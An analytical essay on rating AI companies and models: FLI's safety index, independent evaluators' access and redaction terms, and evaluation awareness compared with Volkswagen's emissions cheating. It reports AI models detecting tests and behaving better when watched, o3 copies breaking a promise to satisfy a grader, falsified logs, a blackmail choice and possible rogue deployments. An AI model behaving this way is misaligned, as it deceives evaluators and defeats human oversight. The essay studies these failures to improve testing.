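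FLI's reviewers found that companies rarely examine these internal risks. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company. A rating of the product alone would not have shown this.

Company grades also help people who choose between companies instead of products, such as researchers deciding where to work, investors deciding what to fund, and governments deciding which companies to watch most closely. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Company grades may therefore help with bystander harm, because a researcher may refuse to join a company that neglects it, even if customers don't mind.

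### A campaigner as grader

FLI takes political positions on AI, and some of its indicators are about politics as much as safety practice. Companies can gain credit for their positions on AI laws, for limiting military work, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Readers who think defence work is legitimate or oppose the ban have reason to discount those parts of the grade.

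Signing a statement also takes little effort. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the chief executive of Z.ai had signed that statement, while the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not. Z.ai still failed on existential safety, so the reviewers evidently didn't give the signature much weight. But companies get credit on another indicator simply for answering FLI's survey, and FLI reports that companies without a safety framework got a little credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic".

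Other raters also have interests of their own. Insurers pay for IIHS's crash tests, for example, and people still accept the results. But crash tests leave less room for the tester's opinions, because anyone can measure how far a pillar moved. A grade for "existential safety strategy" depends on what the reviewer thinks could go wrong. If FLI's outlook biases the grades, it probably lowers them for every company and has less effect on the ranking. Unlike many carmakers at Euro NCAP, the AI companies don't sponsor their own assessments.

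### Top of the class, and "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short public statement about the company, which FLI had ranked first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the signatories as a rare coalition. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

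Three of the signatories hold senior posts at FLI, including its chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre. David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, also signed. The statement may be consistent with the index, which had given Anthropic a D+ for existential safety. FLI wrote in July that even the strongest companies were far from adequate, and the statement doesn't claim that any rival is safer. But Krueger's signature will make it harder for Anthropic to accept his next grade as impartial. The Center for AI Safety also supplies some of the benchmarks in the index.

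A ranking can show which company is best without showing whether that company meets the standard the situation requires. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This distinction matters little for most cars, since a buyer who needs a car can do no better than the safest one. With AI, people also disagree about whether anyone should be building the product. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, asks in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. He has no confident answer, but thinks anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

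The company with the best practices could be the most dangerous one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). That opinion is second-hand, but it could be true of a company with a top grade, because the index doesn't adjust for how powerful a company's models are. Suppose one company prevents nine out of ten dangerous failures and another prevents none. If the first company's models are capable of twenty times as many failures, it still lets through twice as many. Mistral came last in the index, but a developer with weaker models may pose less risk of catastrophe than the leaders.

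Ten days after the statement, Anthropic answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety", in which it would show that careful development can succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety. Crash ratings got carmakers to compete on safety in roughly this way. But all four companies at the top of the index have so far weakened their pledges on pausing, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

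## Outside evaluators of frontier models: independence and access

The Future of Life Institute has to rely on AI companies' own accounts of much of what happens inside them. A few outside evaluators can check for themselves, but only as far as the companies allow. Two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, study whether AI systems could escape their developers' control. Governments run two others, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

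Crash testers don't need the carmaker's permission. The British government bought two Rover 100s to test, and Rover could not stop the tests or hide the results.

### What a tester can buy

The closest equivalent to buying a car to test is paying for a frontier model like any other customer, which is enough to measure refusals. An open-weight model is easier to test than a car, because anyone can download it and try to remove its safeguards. But a proprietary model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can limit the tester's requests or close the account.

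A paying customer also gets the model with its safeguards switched on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that limits on use can leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics. Any warning also comes late, because the model is already on sale. Customers can't test the models that a company keeps for its own use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise from these models, for example if a model with goals its developer never intended tampers with its successor.

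Evaluators therefore negotiate with developers for better access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning the model writes first. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access is complete and lets the evaluator train the model further.

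At any of these levels, the developer may also supply a version that doesn't refuse requests, or turn off the filters around the model. Evaluators need this to measure dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held, but not whether the model could give correct instructions to an attacker who got past them.

Charnock and colleagues found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators usually had days rather than weeks to test a model. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Rushed evaluators can miss a dangerous capability, and their report then reads like one on a safe model.

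### Who pays and who may publish

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and UK AISI also funds it. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies support its work in kind by giving it large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo markets a monitoring tool for AI systems alongside its research, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about what their AI is doing.

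Evaluators' rights to publish have grown from almost nothing. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model but called the results preliminary and partial. They compared o1 with other models only to help researchers interpret the results, whereas NHTSA published its crash tests so that buyers could compare cars.

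The evaluators have since gained more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo and both government institutes early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one METR exercise, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

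### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next big assessment shows how such an evaluation runs from access to publication. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because progress could become too fast for people to control if AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

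The main public evidence is an index that combines the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

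Anthropic then had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after the work ended. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help competitors speed up their own work.

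METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the finding for themselves, as if Rover had let Euro NCAP publish the single star but not how far the pillar moved. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version.

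Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

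An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to go easy on that company. METR's record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

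Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. This is weak evidence of how a company would treat a seriously damaging finding, and nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo and Transluce have published many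 of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Main question | How much is AI speeding up research? | Do models try to subvert their developer's control? | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? |
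| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and some researchers | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact anything not public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

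The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because evaluators work inside a company partly to examine models that outsiders can't use. Transluce will see at least one such model but can tell the public only about released ones. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the foundation controls OpenAI.

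OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. Euro NCAP never needed such a right, but it is valuable here because it lets readers distinguish a test that found no problems from one that was never run.

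Critics thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

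OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce, which says its access is not comparable to an employee's, plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he thinks Altman's promise remains unmet.

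He has more doubts about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may still do useful safety work, but a company is a poor choice to grade a client that might buy it.

### The disputes of September and October 2026

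As AI companies promised evaluators a bigger role, some White House officials and AI executives thought the evaluators were too close to the leading companies, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long prioritized AI risk.

Some outside evaluators had personal ties to the AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR pointed out that it takes no funding from the companies. Others in the field said that the AI research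 community had always been small and that former employees of the leading companies were well qualified to evaluate models.

These replies are reasonable but incomplete. An investigator's spouse could have an interest in a company before formally joining its board. Refusing the companies' money also doesn't remove the influence of friendships or future jobs. OpenAI's new protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address such problems directly.

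The two complaints suggest opposite biases. We would expect friends of the companies to play risks down, and people who entered the field because they feared AI to exaggerate them. METR's published findings don't clearly fit either pattern. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, but it has also repeatedly agreed that the risk from particular models was low. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, so it probably hadn't set out to reach that conclusion.

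Crash testers had a financial interest too, since insurers save money when cars are safer. But outsiders could check a crash test by buying the same car and repeating it. Doubts about METR's motives are harder to settle because outsiders can't check its assessment that way.

Doubts about the science may be more serious. In late September Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Companies also don't make standard, structured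 safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models introduce security flaws into software and how much their answers vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients and so competes for this work, but variation in models' answers is a well-documented problem.

NHTSA also published its first scores before Kahane had checked them against deaths, so an immature science isn't a reason to stop testing. But because the science is immature, evaluators should publish their methods and evidence along with their conclusions, so that other people can find the mistakes. Cotra calls for the same thing in her title, and Anthropic's redactions make it harder to do.

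### Results that have to stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public. Publishing a photograph of a crumpled Rover helped buyers and endangered nobody. But if a tester finds that a model gives correct advice on one difficult step in making a biological weapon, publishing the questions and answers would give everyone that advice. An attacker could learn what to ask from the name of the step alone, and which model to use from a low grade for biological safety.

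Evaluators can also leak sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues warn that anyone who studies a model's filters closely learns how to get past them, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

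METR already restricts what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they discuss it by codename. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions like these, along with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and other measures common in industry, can probably make deeper access safe.

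These precautions let an evaluator see secrets, but the public still can't see them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first is a good reason for secrecy regardless of its effect on sales. The second is harder to judge. Details that help a rival build more powerful models faster could increase the danger to everyone, as Anthropic's explanation of its redactions implies, but any company would also want to hide them to protect its business. If the company decides which details are too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld them for safety or for commercial advantage.

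Delaying publication solves part of the problem. A tester can tell the developer about a weakness, wait for a repair and then publish, as software security researchers often do. This works for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model, so a dangerous result about one may have to stay secret for much longer.

A public rating could still give a grade and withhold the dangerous details, as FAR.AI did when it published the cost of breaking each model's safeguards but not all of the attacks. Buyers would then have to trust the tester more than car buyers have had to trust Euro NCAP. Secrecy is more easily combined with a minimum standard, because a regulator can read the secret evidence and stop a release without telling buyers why. A rating works only through what buyers and the press can see.

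### Proposals for a stronger tester

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis's essay prompted these talks, so the two are better seen as one proposal.

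FINRA is a private organisation that American brokerage firms must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules for its members, which a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve. It also inspects the firms and can fine or expel them. The next table compares FINRA with the car testers and with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| | Sets the test or rules | Pays | Publishes | Can force a change |
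|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NCAP | NHTSA | Taxpayers | NHTSA | Not through ratings, though NHTSA also enforces legal standards |
| Euro NCAP | Its members | Members and carmakers | Euro NCAP | No |
| IIHS | IIHS | Insurers | IIHS | No |
| FINRA | FINRA, with government approval | Mostly the firms it regulates | FINRA | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the agreed access | METR's donors | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | No |

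A body that copied FINRA would have steady funding and the power to punish, which Euro NCAP and IIHS lack. The companies it tested would pay for it, as issuers pay bond rating agencies, but a developer unhappy with its result could not switch to a competitor. The greater weakness is that FINRA's power comes from the law. If the leading AI companies set up such a body by themselves, a developer could refuse to join, or leave when the tests became inconvenient. The developers that stayed out might matter most, because the public's safety depends largely on whichever capable model has the weakest protections.

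The White House has favoured leaving the matter to the industry. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and would look hard for faults, but they would have reason to exaggerate them. Few companies would want a competitor studying an unreleased product.

Two other proposals would legally require developers to let outside evaluators test their models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The effect of either proposal would depend heavily on who chose and paid the evaluators.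 A developer that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. A public agency could prevent that by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers.

Audits also differ from ratings because an audit usually checks whether a company meets a set of requirements, so two companies could pass with very different levels of safety. To compare them, evaluators would need to report results on the same scale. The Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI, from November 2026, has a common hazard scale, which could help. But a scale can't make up for unequal access. If one developer gives evaluators eleven weeks and another gives them four days, the second may look safer only because the evaluators had less time to find problems.

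Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find. The car ratings are a partial counterexample. Makers strengthened 97 vehicles after the small overlap test, although IIHS couldn't require any changes. But IIHS could test any car on sale, publish every measurement and give buyers a grade they understood. The AI evaluators publish long assessments of one company at a time, give no grade and omit some material at the company's request.

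IIHS's funding would be hard to copy, because an AI equivalent would need insurers that pay for a large share of the harm AI causes. Euro NCAP's early years are a more practical example. A national government paid for the first tests, and motoring clubs and consumer groups joined it. AI already has government institutes and donor-funded evaluators, and UK AISI helps to fund METR. These institutes and evaluators could jointly run one set of tests on every leading model and publish the results.

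But evaluators would still need developers' consent to test models before release or without safeguards. A law could remove that obstacle by giving approved testers a right to the same access and testing time at every frontier developer, without setting a pass mark for the models. It could also let a public agency decide what to redact. The agency would see the full results and could withhold the dangerous parts while leaving in those that would only embarrass the company.

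## Models that recognise a test, compared with Volkswagen's emissions software

Even an evaluator with complete access gets a misleading result if the product behaves differently during the test. A car can't do this in a crash test, because its steel bends the same way against a laboratory barrier as against a bridge pillar. Its maker can still design for the test in advance, as Toyota did when it strengthened only the driver's side of the RAV4. Exhaust emissions, however, can change during a test, because the software that controls how cleanly an engine runs can react to test conditions.

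### How Volkswagen's diesels recognised the laboratory

For an official emissions test, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory, with nobody steering, and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these signals matched the test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it switched to what Volkswagen called the "road calibration", which weakened the controls and let out far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

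The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions while trying to confirm that diesels sold in America were clean. It expected them to be clean because American limits were stricter than European ones, and it paid engineers at West Virginia University to test them on the road. In 2013 the engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in a government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable.

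The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian regulators tested the update and found that it helped little. The company admitted to the test-detecting software only in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

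### Can a model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters well beyond public ratings because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base decisions about releasing and safeguarding models partly on test results, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes the company's testing methods and their weaknesses. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), reports that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Discussions of the subject often treat three claims as one: that a model can recognise a test, that it says so, and that it behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and changed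 the car's behaviour without disclosing either. For AI models, the evidence for the three claims differs a lot.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is strong. In the first systematic study, from 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. The researchers proposed that testers should measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, separately, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

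A year later, models could recognise standard tests almost perfectly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify complete records of its own work by whether they came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The mislabelled conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Such cues resemble the fixed pattern of speeds in an emissions test.

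This method measures what a model can do when asked directly and shown the whole record. A model working on a task may never consider the question.

### Does it say so?

To check whether a model recognises a test, researchers use another AI model to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that its speaker first saw spontaneous remarks of this kind in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that American models made such remarks first, but that Chinese models, which started the year close to zero, had nearly caught up by June 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

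Models can recognise tests much more often than they mention them. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2. The right-hand column counts only remarks about alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Source of the records | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
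| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| Four tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics | 98.9–100% | 0% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |

In the tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2 could identify every record but had mentioned an alignment test in about one in 80, so a model not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. These methods are new and may miss some signs. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

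### Does it behave differently?

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers have to change what the model takes the situation to be and keep everything else the same. Anthropic did this with one of its Claude models by damping the internal signal that distinguishes a test from a conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread. Damping random signals had much less effect, so the disturbance itself probably didn't cause the increase.

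*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a simpler experiment. Two Claude models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, and in one condition the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

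Anthropic's figures also suggest that its newer models react more to tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audits, a judge found internal evidence that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for three slightly older models was 32 to 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without those estimates, nobody can use the 43 percent figure to correct a safety score.

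A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it, and some models behave worse. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a challenge to its abilities. In one case, it concluded that the "solution" was to blackmail a character called Kyle.

OpenAI found something similar on a larger scale. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that encountered a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real work. Some of that gap could arise because test situations are harder than those in ordinary work. However, the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of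 the test. In a further experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and telling it a false purpose made its behaviour substantially worse.

This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described what the benchmark measured. Recognising a test seems to affect models' behaviour less than what they infer the test rewards.

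An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, tested that idea. The researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about how they would be graded. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by editing a certain file, and made it promise a supervisor not to edit that file. Copies that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for copies that believed it rewarded honesty. The documents also said that the company's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the copies were following the grader and not the leaders. The copies came from a late stage of o3's training, and the released model may behave differently.

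### A switch that nobody wrote

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. An AI model can develop the ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks how often o3's reasoning mentioned alignment tests as the model was trained. The share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stage that rewarded the model for solving difficult problems, before any safety training. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests at that stage. The increase probably happened because working out how a grader will judge an answer helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task, so training strengthens that habit. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because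 in one test the habit grew while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

Unlike Volkswagen, an AI developer may itself be misled by the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much of the evidence against their own tests, whereas Volkswagen denied the problem for more than a year. But a developer still benefits from an inflated score, so it has less reason to look for a fault that raises its model's score than for one that lowers it.

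The fault is also harder to repair in an AI model. Once Volkswagen had admitted what its software did, engineers could find the relevant code and change it, but an AI model has no separate piece of code for recognising tests. If a developer trains a model not to mention tests, the model may still recognise them without saying so.

OpenAI already has a test result that it can't fully interpret. In the test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the training stage that rewarded problem-solving and the model's release, the share of cases in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and the share in which it reasoned about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading and monitoring.

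### How far a test can understate the problem

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate r when it doesn't. If it recognises a share q of the tests, then:

Measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × r

In real use, a model that rarely suspects a test misbehaves at close to r. The next table compares two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised (q) | 90% | 20% |
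| Misbehaviour in recognised tests (a) | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour otherwise (r) | 10% | 6% |
| **Measured rate** | **2.8%** | **5.2%** |
| **Rate in real use** | **10%** | **6%** |

The test understates Model A's rate by a factor of more than three and ranks the two models in the wrong order. A buyer who trusted the rating would choose the worse model. More test questions wouldn't correct the error, because it doesn't come from chance.

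A new model can also appear safer than its predecessor just because it recognises more of the tests. If Model A had recognised half of the tests instead of 90 percent, its measured rate would have been 6 percent, even though it would have treated real users the same way.

The formula also suggests some caution about Fable 5.2. Its 34 percent rate of shortcuts came from runs without the added line, but the model may have recognised some of those as tests anyway. If it recognised half of them and took shortcuts in 7 percent of those, its rate in the other half would have been:

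(34 − 0.5 × 7) / 0.5 = 61 percent

That is slightly above Fable 5.1's 57 percent, so an apparent improvement in honesty could have come entirely from the model recognising the test. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be zero.

When a model behaves worse in tests than in real use, a is larger than r and the measured rate is too high. OpenAI's six models may be safer in real use than their scores indicate. A rating can't rely on that, because the size of the error differs between models and a developer could remove it from one model but not another.

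### The counterpart of a road test

Europe responded to the emissions scandal by adding a road test. From September 2017, new car designs had to pass it as well as the laboratory test, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI testers can likewise make their tests more like real use, or measure how models behave in real use.

Making a test realistic means removing the cues that reveal it, which is difficult when testing agents. An agent may open files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and a single implausible reply can reveal the test. But giving an untested agent access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the replies. At first, a judge comparing a real record with an imitation mistook the imitation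 for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. After they gave the imitator a copy of the original files, past replies from similar tasks and other help, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still be able to tell the difference.

For ordinary chat, they took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and cut each one off before one of the model's replies. A new model then wrote that reply, and graders counted how often it misbehaved. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

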